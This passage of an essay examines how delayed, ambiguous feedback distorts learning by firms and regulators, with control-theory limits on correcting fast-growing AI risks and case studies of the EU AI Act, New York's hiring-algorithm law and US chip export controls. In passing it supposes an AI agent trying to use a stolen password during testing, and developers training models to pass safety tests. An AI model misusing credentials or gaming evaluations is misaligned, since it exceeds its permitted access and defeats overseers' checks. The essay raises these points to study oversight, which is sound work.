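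The published paper, *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, adds a second group, experienced managers. Long delays drew them towards quick returns too. Delay and uncertainty made people more likely to keep the strategy they had favoured from the start. Managers were more confident in their initial views than other participants, and did worse than the others when the simulated firm did not work as expected. Experience elsewhere may therefore hinder as well as help someone who moves into AI regulation from, say, banking or medicines.

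In Rahmandad's 2008 simulation, delays made organisations more different from one another, because each became attached to whatever had happened to work early on. In the experiments, delays could instead make people more alike, probably because the human players shared some expectations and could all see the same quick profit. AI companies hire from the same small field and watch the same benchmarks, so they seem more likely to share a mistake than to make different ones, and comparing companies will not reveal a shared mistake.

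Knowing about the delay was enough for the four simulated learners, but it may not be enough for people. Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec ran a simpler experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between two buttons, and their earlier choices affected what each button paid. According to isee systems' *Stella® Architect Powers Management Experimentation at MIT* (2021), a newsletter article from the maker of the simulation software, people had trouble even when they knew everything about how the task worked and had plenty of hints, and many learned exactly the wrong lesson.

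### The capability trap

The results discussed so far were late but fairly clear. In a real organisation, results are usually both late and ambiguous, so people can read a failure as support for the policy that caused it.

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) reports this pattern in a division of an American carmaker. Suppose a factory is missing its production target. The manager can improve the way the factory works, which takes time, or press the staff to work harder. Staff under pressure shift time from maintenance and improvement to production, so output rises at once. Later, machines break down more often and output falls. The manager presses harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*.

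The early rise in output has two possible explanations. The staff may have been slacking until the manager put pressure on them, or they may have stopped looking after the machines. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers tend to believe the first, because people generally blame other people before they blame a system. The pressure then seems to have worked, which supports the manager's belief that the staff were lazy. When output falls again, the manager blames laziness again. Repenning and Sterman call this a *self-confirming attribution error*.

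The theory is based on 64 interviews with 56 people about two improvement programmes, along with company records. One programme reduced the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one day between 1988 and 1995. The other, which aimed to speed up product development, missed most of its goals, although it followed the usual advice about organisational change more closely. The same executive led both, so a difference in leadership can't easily explain the contrast. In the successful programme, the first plant cut its production time by more than half within a year, so people soon had a reason to continue.

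But the researchers picked these programmes because one was a dramatic success and the other a dramatic failure, and they did the interviews after both had ended. The study is good evidence that the trap can happen, but these choices make it a poor basis for estimating how often.

An AI developer could fall into the same trap. Suppose it moves engineers from maintaining its safety evaluations to finishing a product. The product ships sooner, and the evaluations keep producing reassuring results for a while, partly because nobody is updating them to look for new problems. Managers might conclude that the evaluation team had been too large.

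### Superstitious learning

In a 1988 review of research on organisational learning, Barbara Levitt and James March used the term *superstitious learning* for cases in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. They pointed out that almost anything an organisation does will seem to work in very good times and nothing will in very bad times, so the organisation learns little about its own methods in either case.

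Superstitious learning can happen even when an action has no effect, whereas the capability trap requires an action that temporarily raises output. If a government sets up an AI safety office just before a quiet period, officials will probably keep the office's first procedures, even if they were arbitrary, because they were in use when things went well.

### Giving up after bad luck

People can also learn too little because they stop trying something. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March suggested that people and organisations may seem averse to risk and change because of how they learn, even if they have no such aversion. Denrell and March called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

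Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes how people who overestimate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, while people who underestimate it avoid it and never find out.

Suppose a hundred laboratories each try a new safety technique that works 60% of the time. In 40 of them the first attempt fails, and they drop the technique for good, believing it never works. The other 60 keep using it until they know its true success rate. On average, the laboratories then believe it works 36% of the time, so the field badly underrates the technique even though no laboratory has misread its own results.

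This can happen even if laboratories don't abandon the technique completely. Denrell extends the argument to people who choose an option less often when they think it is worse. They gather less evidence about it, so they correct a low estimate more slowly than a high one.

Delay makes this worse for any option whose drawbacks come before its benefits. A risky option disappoints early on only through bad luck, whereas an option that takes a year to produce benefits will disappoint everyone who judges it after three months.

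### Carrying on after good luck

Good luck can mislead people just as much. A near-miss is an event in which only chance prevented a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat near-misses as warnings.

In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager's decisions. Some read that the mission had succeeded, others that it had narrowly escaped failure, and others that it had failed. Ratings were similar for the near-miss and the success, but significantly different for the failure. So participants who knew that luck had saved the mission still gave the manager credit for the outcome.

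In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one study, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same information about the risk of failure, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. People who knew about near-misses chose the riskier option more often.

This might be reasonable if the near-misses had taught them that failure was unlikely. Suppose an operator thinks the chance of failure on each run is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. After three runs without a failure, 10% is about twice as likely as 30%, and the operator's estimate should fall from 20% to about 16%. Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation did not fit well. Participants felt safer after near-misses but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

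A near-miss can even be a reason to raise the estimate of risk. If testers find that an AI agent tried to use a stolen password and failed only because the password had expired, they have learned that the agent will try to use stolen passwords. A company that records the test as a success loses that information.

### Three errors to expect

These studies suggest that institutions that get late and ambiguous results will tend to prefer quick returns, keep their prior beliefs and attribute results to the wrong cause. Observers of AI developers and regulators could look for each tendency separately.

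A laboratory that prefers quick results will choose alignment techniques by how soon they improve a score. The longer a technique takes to show results, the less support it will get, even if researchers expect it to work better on later models. Choosing the quicker technique is sometimes reasonable, because a method that takes five years to show results may arrive too late to be useful.

If people keep their prior beliefs, those who disagreed about AI risks at the start will still disagree after years of watching the same events, and the most experienced may change their minds least. A developer who is convinced that a slow safety programme is worthwhile will continue it through the early period when it seems to be failing, while someone with no firm opinion may cancel it. This is an advantage if the programme is in fact worthwhile, but a developer who is wrongly convinced will also continue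 a worthless one.

Crediting the wrong cause probably makes people more confident in whatever they were doing while things went well. Suppose one country regulates AI strictly, another hardly regulates it, and neither has a serious incident for five years. Officials in the first country may become more confident that strict rules prevent disasters, while officials in the second may become more confident that such rules are unnecessary.

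## How fast must feedback be to steer something that is growing?

Better judgment would prevent many of the errors people made in the experiments. But delay would limit even a regulator who counted every measure under way, knew how long each took to work and never blamed the wrong cause, because a problem keeps changing before a correction takes effect.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, describes control as a loop in which someone observes a system, compares it with what they intended and intervenes when the two diverge. Engineers can calculate how fast such a loop has to run. The relevant delay, τ, is the time from when a problem reaches some level to when a correction based on that level takes effect. For a regulator, it includes the time spent noticing, deciding and acting.

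### If the problem does not grow by itself

Let *x* be the number of unsafe products on the market beyond what a regulator will accept. It stays the same until the regulator acts. The regulator removes products in proportion to *x*, at a strength *b*, but works from a figure that is τ months old:

dx/dt = −b × x(t − τ)

The effect of the delay τ depends on *b*τ. If *b*τ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the excess shrinks smoothly to zero. If *b*τ is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the regulator overshoots and removes some acceptable products too, then lets too many back in, but the swings die out. If *b*τ is above π/2, each swing is bigger than the last. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives these limits with *b* scaled to 1, and *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives them for any *b*.

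The lower limit comes from assuming that the excess shrinks smoothly, as e^(−st) for some rate *s*. Substituting this into the equation gives bτ = sτ × e^(−sτ), which is never more than 1/e. At the upper limit, the excess oscillates forever without growing or shrinking, like cos(ωt). This requires ω = b and ωτ = π/2, so the delay is a quarter of a cycle. The regulator therefore acts most strongly just as the excess passes through zero, when no action is needed.

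With a 12-month delay, the regulator can remove the excess at about 3% a month without overshooting. At 13% a month, the swings never die out, and each lasts four years. The factor π/2 also appears in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022), which models a government adjusting restrictions using old data. In that model, the delay has to be short compared with the time people stay infectious.

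A patient regulator can therefore cope with any delay, however long, by correcting gently enough. This stops working once the problem grows by itself.

### If the problem grows

Suppose *x* also grows at a rate *a*:

dx/dt = a × x(t) − b × x(t − τ)

Now *b* has to be larger than *a*, or the problem will outgrow the correction. It also has to be small enough to avoid growing swings. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that the longest delay a given *b* can tolerate is

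arccos(a/b) / √(b² − a²)

The longest delay at which correction still works is greatest when *b* is barely above *a*, and even then it is less than 1/*a*. So if *aτ* is 1 or more, no strength of proportional correction will work.

To see why, suppose *b* equals *a*, so that the correction would exactly cancel the problem's growth if its level were steady. If the level is instead rising by 1 unit a month, the correction is based on a reading τ months old, which is τ units too low, so it falls short by aτ units a month. When aτ is at least 1, the shortfall is at least as large as the original rise, so the problem keeps rising. A much stronger correction would reverse the rise but cause swings that grow over time.

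The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that AI models' time horizons, the length of task they complete half the time, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, so *a* is about 0.19 a month and the longest possible delay is about 5.2 months. Well before that, the regulator runs out of room for error:

| Delay | Strengths of correction that work, as a multiple of the growth rate |
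|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 to 7.5 |
| 3 months | 1 to 2.1 |
| 5 months | 1 to 1.06 |
| 5.2 months or more | None |

With a five-month delay, the regulator would have to set the correction no more than 6% above the growth rate, and nobody knows the growth rate of any AI risk that precisely. With a 12-month delay, it could control only a problem that takes more than about 8.3 months to double. If noticing, deciding and acting take five years in total, the doubling time has to be longer than about three and a half years. Since only the product of the growth rate and the delay (aτ) matters, halving the growth rate helps as much as halving the delay.

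These numbers do not give a deadline for AI regulation, because they measure growth in AI capability rather than harm. Harm also depends on who uses the models, what for and with what safeguards, so it may grow more slowly than capability, or in jumps. The growth rate may not apply to capability in general either. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

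The limit also applies only to a regulator who waits to see how bad a problem is and then responds in proportion. Regulators can instead restrict the supply of chips, forecast problems, or agree in advance on what would make them act.

### Controlling an epidemic with old data

*Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) examines whether governments could steer the epidemic in early 2020 using daily test reports. It uses a simple model fitted to the outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK. A change in infections took 9 to 12 days to show up in the reports, and decisions took another few days. Before full lockdown, cases were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days.

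Officials also did not know how well their measures worked. One estimate of how much a lockdown reduced transmission ranged from 10% to 80%. Casella allowed for this uncertainty by using a standard engineering rule that the delay must be less than 0.225 of the doubling time. The theoretical limit of 1/a is 1.44 doubling times, so this rule is more than six times as strict. For something that doubles every 3.6 months, it allows a delay of less than four weeks. A regulator with a 12-month delay could manage only a problem that takes about four and a half years or longer to double.

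Casella concluded that governments could fine-tune restrictions only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would raise that limit to just 1.2. But a lockdown strong enough to make cases fall could work without fine-tuning, because cases would no longer grow while officials waited for data.

Governments had to start early, though. Active cases peaked at eight times their level at the start of lockdown in Italy, and at ten times in France. A government that waited until its hospitals were half full would have acted far too late. Casella admits that no theorem rules out a cleverer way of fine-tuning the restrictions.

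An AI regulator could likewise halt a dangerous use of AI instead of adjusting restrictions month by month. It would need much less precise information about the size of the problem, but a mistaken halt could do serious harm, and ambiguous evidence makes such mistakes more likely.

### What forecasting can and cannot do

A regulator can also respond to how large the problem will be when the correction takes effect. In Kunisch and Rodrigues's method, the controller estimates the current level, projects it forward by the delay τ, including the effect of every correction already on its way, and chooses the next correction to suit the projected level. Including those earlier corrections is like counting every order still in the supply line, which few players did in the Beer Distribution Game.

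If the estimates are right and the delay is known, forecasting removes the limit on aτ. The controller still can't affect anything until the first correction arrives, but after that it can hold the problem steady. Kunisch and Rodrigues tested this on a simulated heat-like process that grew when left alone. Corrections that worked without a delay made the process unstable when they arrived late, and forecasting made it stable again. When the simulated sensors were noisy, the process settled near the target, with an error proportional to the noise.

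Fast growth makes that remaining error large. Something that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, so an error in today's estimate becomes about ten times as large in a forecast for next year. If the regulator thinks the doubling time is 4.5 months, it will forecast 6.3-fold growth and prepare for a problem 37% smaller than the actual one.

People face the same difficulty when they balance a stick on one hand. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain that a short stick is harder to balance than a long one because it falls faster, while the person still takes about 0.3 seconds to see and respond. They prove that in the worst case, measurement errors grow by a factor of at least e^(aτ), whatever strategy the person uses. For a 3.6-month doubling time and a 12-month delay, this minimum is again about ten. Better forecasting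 methods can't lower it, but more accurate measurement leaves less error to multiply.

Forecasting also works less well when the regulator does not know the delay. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a result that if a linear controller with fixed settings must work for every delay from zero up to some maximum, that maximum can't exceed 2/a. This is twice the limit for proportional correction, or about 10.4 months in the AI example. A regulator who doesn't know whether a rule will take three months or two years to work therefore can't rely on a formula of this kind to compensate.

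### What delay costs an ideal learner

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows which way to push, but often it also has to find out which rule works best. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) calculates how delay affects algorithms that learn from a long series of choices. It measures *regret*, how much less a learner earns than it would have by making the single best choice every time.

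When outcomes come from a random process that never changes, delay adds a fixed amount to the upper bound on regret, which is the loss compared with always making the best choice. Suppose a regulator chooses between two rules every month, one of which does 1 unit more harm a month than the other, and results take eight months to arrive. The delay adds at most 8 units of harm in total, whether the regulator continues for ten years or a hundred. Late results are as informative as early ones, so the delay adds only the harm from worse choices made while waiting.

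When an adversary can choose the outcomes, delay multiplies the bound on regret instead. To handle an eight-month delay, Joulani and colleagues' method runs nine copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy receives the result of its last choice before making another. But each copy learns from only a ninth of the results. If regret grows with the square root of the number of choices, as it typically does, the bound is three times as high as it would be without delay, however long the learner continues.

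Joulani and colleagues think this contrast is real. They had proof that the bounds could not be much improved, but only for learners who see how every option would have done. A regulator usually sees only the results of the rule it adopted.

A radiation exposure limit is close to the stable case, since radiation does not respond to the limit. A rule that companies lobby over or game is closer to the adversarial case. If companies train their models to pass a particular safety test, last year's results are a poor guide to what the test will catch this year. But companies' interests are fairly predictable and they can't change everything at once, so they are not the worst opponents. The harm from delay probably lies somewhere between the two cases.

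### When the people being regulated react

*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) simulates an institution that punishes misbehaviour using old information. In each of 500 steps, 240 agents on a network chose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour. Radical behaviour earned the highest reward unless the institution punished it. The institution punished more when average activity had been high some steps earlier.

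Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents ignored punishment, reactive agents responded only to the latest alarm signal, and learning agents used past rewards and punishments to estimate which behaviour brought the best results. Itkin ran each combination of agent type and delay 50 times and counted the "runaway" runs, in which more than 40% of the agents were radical at some point in the second half of the run.

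| Delay (steps) | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents were completely stable without a delay. With a delay of two steps, 90% of their runs were still stable, but with three steps 62% went out of control. These agents all became radical at once whenever the alarm was low, and the delayed punishment arrived after the surge had already happened. Learning agents remembered earlier punishments, so they were slower to exploit a quiet period. The fixed agents were immune to the delay only because punishment had no effect on them, so the institution could not deter them.

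"Runaway" is a strong word for what happened, because the radical share swung up and down and its average over the second half of a run never exceeded 30%. The percentages also depend on the threshold Itkin chose. Raising it from 40% to 50% lowers the figure for reactive agents at a delay of 20 from 96% to 64%, though the order of the three kinds of agent stays the same. The agents could not talk to one another or plan together, as companies can, and a step does not correspond to any number of months. The simulation therefore supports the claim that delay alone can destabilise a system of rules and reactions, but regulators can't use it to decide how much delay is safe.

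Itkin also tried giving the institution its own learning algorithm, which received the same outdated information. The share of runaway runs fell from 32% to 20%, but milder swings became more common, and with 50 runs the drop could have been due to chance.

At a delay of 15 steps, 64% of simulations with learning agents ran away when the institution switched abruptly from tolerance to punishment, compared with 16% when it increased punishment gradually. Itkin therefore advises institutions to respond gradually. That is sensible when the behaviour levels off by itself, as it does in this simulation, where the radical share can't exceed 100%. But if a problem keeps growing, a correction weaker than the growth will fail even without a delay.

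## What have regulators been able to learn from AI rules so far?

Regulators have learned fairly quickly what their AI rules cost companies and how companies get around them, but they know much less about whether the rules reduce harm. The European Union has postponed the requirements it would have learned the most from. New York City has enforced a law on hiring algorithms since 2023, but outsiders can't tell which employers are breaking it. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, and people still disagree about whether the restrictions have worked.

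### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Companies that develop general-purpose models have separate duties.

The European Commission proposed the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) in April 2021. The act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were due to apply in stages until August 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates for high-risk systems.

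| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the act | – |
| 1 August 2024 | Act comes into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans begin to apply | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses (originally 2 August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
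| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

The EU took longer to turn its proposal for the AI Act into law than OpenAI took to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3 was ten months old when the Commission proposed the act. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating. The legislators added duties for general-purpose models that the Commission had not proposed. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, six weeks after the act came into force. It released GPT-5 five days after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

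The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months. At the rate METR estimated, AI models' time horizons would grow about 22-fold in that time. This comparison probably overstates the problem for products such as hiring tools, which may not use frontier models and may change little from year to year.

The EU changed the dates much faster than it had written the act. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position the following June. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk uses would have begun to apply. During those eight months, companies had to prepare for a deadline that legislators were working to change.

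The legislators explained that companies did not yet have technical standards for how to comply, and that some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would supervise those companies. So most of the extra delay came from putting the decision into effect, after the EU had noticed the problem and decided what to do.

### Duties on order

In December 2026, most of the EU's high-risk duties were law but did not apply yet, a little like beer that a player in the Beer Distribution Game has ordered but not received. An official who looks at the harm AI is doing in 2027 and concludes that the AI Act is too weak may be making the same mistake as the players who forgot what they had ordered.

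The analogy is imperfect because legislators can weaken or repeal a duty before it applies, while players can't cancel beer that is on its way. So an official who counts every enacted duty in full may expect too much. Companies may also start complying before a duty applies, whereas beer adds nothing to a player's stock until it arrives.

Even after the new dates, the effects will appear slowly. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The postponement gives companies more time to put such systems on the market. A researcher who compares harm in 2027 with harm in 2028 will be looking at many of the same products in both years.

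### What the EU has learned

The EU staggered the duties partly so that experience with the early ones could inform the later ones. So far, that experience has mostly been about the costs of complying. For example, the original act required companies to make sure their staff had enough knowledge of AI. In 2026, legislators replaced this with a weaker duty to take measures that help staff learn about it. To explain the change, the EU cited companies' experience and data on the burden of complying, especially for smaller firms. It cited no evidence about whether staff had learned more or made fewer mistakes.

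This may still have been the right decision, since a duty can be expensive and useless. But companies notice the cost of a training course immediately, while any mistakes it prevents are hard for anyone to notice. Legislators who revise rules as soon as feedback comes in will therefore tend to respond to costs.

Legislators also used the amendments to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Victims can see this harm and often know what kind of tool caused it, so legislators did not need years of data to justify a ban.

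The postponement saves companies money now and may leave other people worse off later, so it resembles the preference for quick returns seen in experiments with delayed feedback. But the record does not show that legislators made this error, since they may have been right that companies could not comply properly without standards. Nor does it show whether they kept their prior beliefs despite the evidence, because the high-risk duties have not yet produced any results. Legislators do risk misidentifying the cause of the unexpectedly heavy burden. They blamed late standards and late authorities, but the duties may also be burdensome in themselves. The EU will be able to separate these explanations only when companies have to comply and the standards are available.

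### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 covers employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check each tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid employers from using a biased tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The *impact ratio* for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though not as proof.

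A city councillor sponsored the bill in early 2020, and the city enacted it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then held two rounds of public comment and postponed the start twice. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

About five months later, 155 Cornell University students looked for evidence that employers were complying (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). Posing as job seekers, they spent up to half an hour searching each of 391 employers' websites and job listings, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that 267 of these employers had jobs open in New York at the time, and that 14 of those (5%) had posted an audit. The researchers also wrote to employers asking them to correct any mistakes.

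The sample included many companies that hire Cornell graduates or run well-known internships, so it doesn't represent all employers in the city. But most of these companies probably have lawyers who know about the law.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

A missing audit does not show that an employer is breaking the law. The employer may not use an automated tool, or may use one that the law does not cover. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit where the students did not look, or it may have had an audit done, disliked the result and kept it private. Some employers may never have heard of the law.

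The law's definition of a tool makes these explanations especially hard to separate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software on similar applicants, while only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and an outsider can't see how much weight a manager gave to a score.

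Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Researchers can count the employers that have complied but not those that have broken the law. The 5% is therefore the share of employers that published an audit, and the share that should have is unknown.

Few complaints can also have several explanations. The law relies on people to report employers, and *Null Compliance* (2024) reported no known complaints. Applicants might have had nothing to complain about, but those who got no notice would usually have had no way of knowing that software rejected them. People who did complain may not have reached the right office. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit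 of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

If each call has a 75% chance of going astray, the chance that all of them do is 24% for five calls but only 0.3% for 20. Lost calls could therefore explain the lack of complaints if only a handful of people tried to complain by phone, but not if a great many did. It seems more likely that few people tried, but we still don't know how many had reason to complain.

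### Audits of the audits

Even the published audits are weak evidence of how common bias is, because employers choose whether to publish. Across the 13 different audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Most tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single one, but lawsuits over published evidence of discrimination may cost far more. A regulator who sees only the published audits has much the same problem as the personnel manager who saw only the people they had hired.

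Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on this and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The audits came from about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies used software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all of it.

Many audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues show that the missing data could often hide an impact ratio below 0.8. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex, the true ratio would be 0.7.

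Annual audits could show whether tools were becoming fairer. But employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. As far as they knew, the city kept no public collection of the audits.

The comptroller's review tested the regulator as well as the employers, which the researchers could not do. DCWP had examined 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. Even if DCWP's one problem was among them, the agency had caught at most about 6% of what the comptroller's staff found. Without the second review, finding one problem in 32 audits would have looked like evidence of good compliance.

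The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 and came out almost six years after the councillor sponsored the bill. It measured enforcement, so it did not show whether the law had reduced discrimination. It also couldn't show how many employers with no published audit should have had one. Inspectors could estimate this by checking how a random sample of those employers use their software. If 30 of 100 sampled employers needed an audit, the city could be fairly confident that the true share was between about 21% and 39%. But according to *Null Compliance*, the law gives DCWP no power to start such investigations on its own initiative.

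DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), written for clients, the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. It expects more aggressive enforcement by the agency, which has a new commissioner, more staff and a new research division. If the city repairs its hotline, complaints may well rise, which could make it look as if hiring tools had become worse.

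Some observers of Local Law 144 credited the wrong cause or read too much into weak evidence. Early news reports suggested that the law made companies prove their software was free of bias, and later ones claimed that everyone ignored it, but the evidence supports neither claim. The comptroller's review shows that DCWP missed problems, but it does not show that officials took the lack of complaints as proof of success. The record also contains no clear sign that officials held on to prior beliefs despite contrary evidence or preferred quick results.

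### The dispute over chip exports

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. The government's stated reasons were mainly military. But Chinese companies have continued to release strong AI models, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this.

Companies quickly and openly exploited the first flaw in the rules. The limits depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data with one another, so Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, made versions with slower connections to sell in China. It announced the first, the A800, in November 2022. Regulators could see the flaw within weeks of issuing the rules, but the United States took about a year to fix it, in October 2023.

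The effect on Chinese AI is much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, another of the slower Nvidia chips. So R1 was partly evidence about a gap in the rules that the United States had closed 15 months earlier, but many people used it to judge the rules then in force.

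There are at least six explanations for China's progress, and each predicts something else that investigators could look for.

| Explanation | What should also be true |
|---|---|
| The controls failed | Chinese developers have about as much computing power as they would have had without the controls |
| The effect is delayed | China falls further behind in computing power each year, and its models later fall further behind too |
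| Stockpiles | Chinese data centres rely on chips bought before each restriction, and progress slows as these wear out or become outdated |
| Smuggling | Banned chips made after a restriction turn up in Chinese data centres |
| Efficiency gains | Other developers who repeat the Chinese methods also need less computing power |
| Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) | Chinese models improve soon after new American models come out, and improve less when developers lose access to them |

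Several of these can be true at once. Smuggling can make the controls fail, and stockpiles can delay their effect. If developers compensate with efficiency gains or distillation, the controls may have cut China's computing power as intended without holding back its models much. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but knowing that a developer used distillation doesn't tell us how much it helped.

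The absolute progress of Chinese AI models is a poor test of chip export controls. Suppose that each year, better methods triple what all developers can do with the same computing power, and American developers also double the number of chips they use, while the controls prevent Chinese developers from adding any. After three years, the Americans can do 216 times as much as at the start and the Chinese 27 times as much. The controls have created an eightfold gap, even though Chinese models have improved enormously. An evaluation after the first year would have found only a twofold gap.

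The figures are invented. The controls may also help Chinese chipmakers, because a Chinese company that can't buy American chips has a stronger reason to buy Chinese ones, which gives those chipmakers money and experience. The controls could therefore slow China at first and help it later, so nobody can judge their overall effect from the first few years alone.

To separate the explanations, investigators would mainly need to know which chips Chinese developers have, when they got them and how much computing power they used to train each model. Smugglers hide their sales, and developers rarely publish how much they spent on failed experiments. The policy has also kept changing. The United States tightened the controls again in December 2024 and restricted another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025. It reversed the H20 restriction that summer, and in January 2026 it began to consider sales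 of the more powerful H200 case by case. A later change in Chinese AI could be a delayed effect of any of these decisions.

The dispute does look like people keeping their prior beliefs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued after R1 came out that the controls had become more important. Both had a commercial interest in their conclusion, since Nvidia had lost sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. But reasonable people can disagree about the same evidence, particularly when it fits six explanations.

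Anyone who treated R1 as a clean test of the 2023 rules credited the wrong cause. There is less sign of the other two errors. Officials made the 2023 change to close a gap they had seen, unlike a player in the beer game who orders more because the first order hasn't arrived. Allowing more sales brings American companies revenue right away, while any harm to security would come later. That fits a preference for quick returns, but also a considered judgment that the controls were helping Chinese chipmakers.

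### Measuring governance lag

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) proposes four measures of how far governments fall behind embodied AI, which is AI in physical machines such as warehouse robots. Liu worries less about job losses themselves than about governments noticing and responding too late.

*Reporting latency* is the time it takes for the use of the machines and their effects on workers' tasks to become reliably visible. *Response time* is the time between a government verifying a sign of trouble and taking substantial action, such as changing a binding duty, opening a formal review or funding support. Speeches and preliminary consultations do not count as substantial action. *Adjustment time* is how long help takes to reach workers after the effects on wages, hours or local employment become measurable. *Coverage* is the share of machines in use that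 standard reports include.

Coverage matters because a government may respond quickly to everything it sees but still miss most of what happens. Employment figures, for instance, may not change when a robot takes over part of a job. If a warehouse uses robots to move goods and people to pack them, the packers keep their jobs but may work fewer hours or at a different pace. Liu proposes that large companies report robots' operating hours and workers' hours by type of task. A government might then start a review if robot hours rose by more than 20% in a year while human hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu offers these figures only as an illustration, and nobody has yet tested the measures in practice.

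The measures would be useful, but the AI rules already in force suggest some problems with them. New York City cannot calculate coverage because it does not know how many tools fall under Local Law 144. Response time starts only when a government has verified a problem, so a government that verifies no problems would never appear slow. Response time also doesn't measure whether a response helps. The EU changed its binding duties within eight months of the Commission's proposal, which would count as fairly quick even though the main change was a postponement.

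### Rules that change what they regulate

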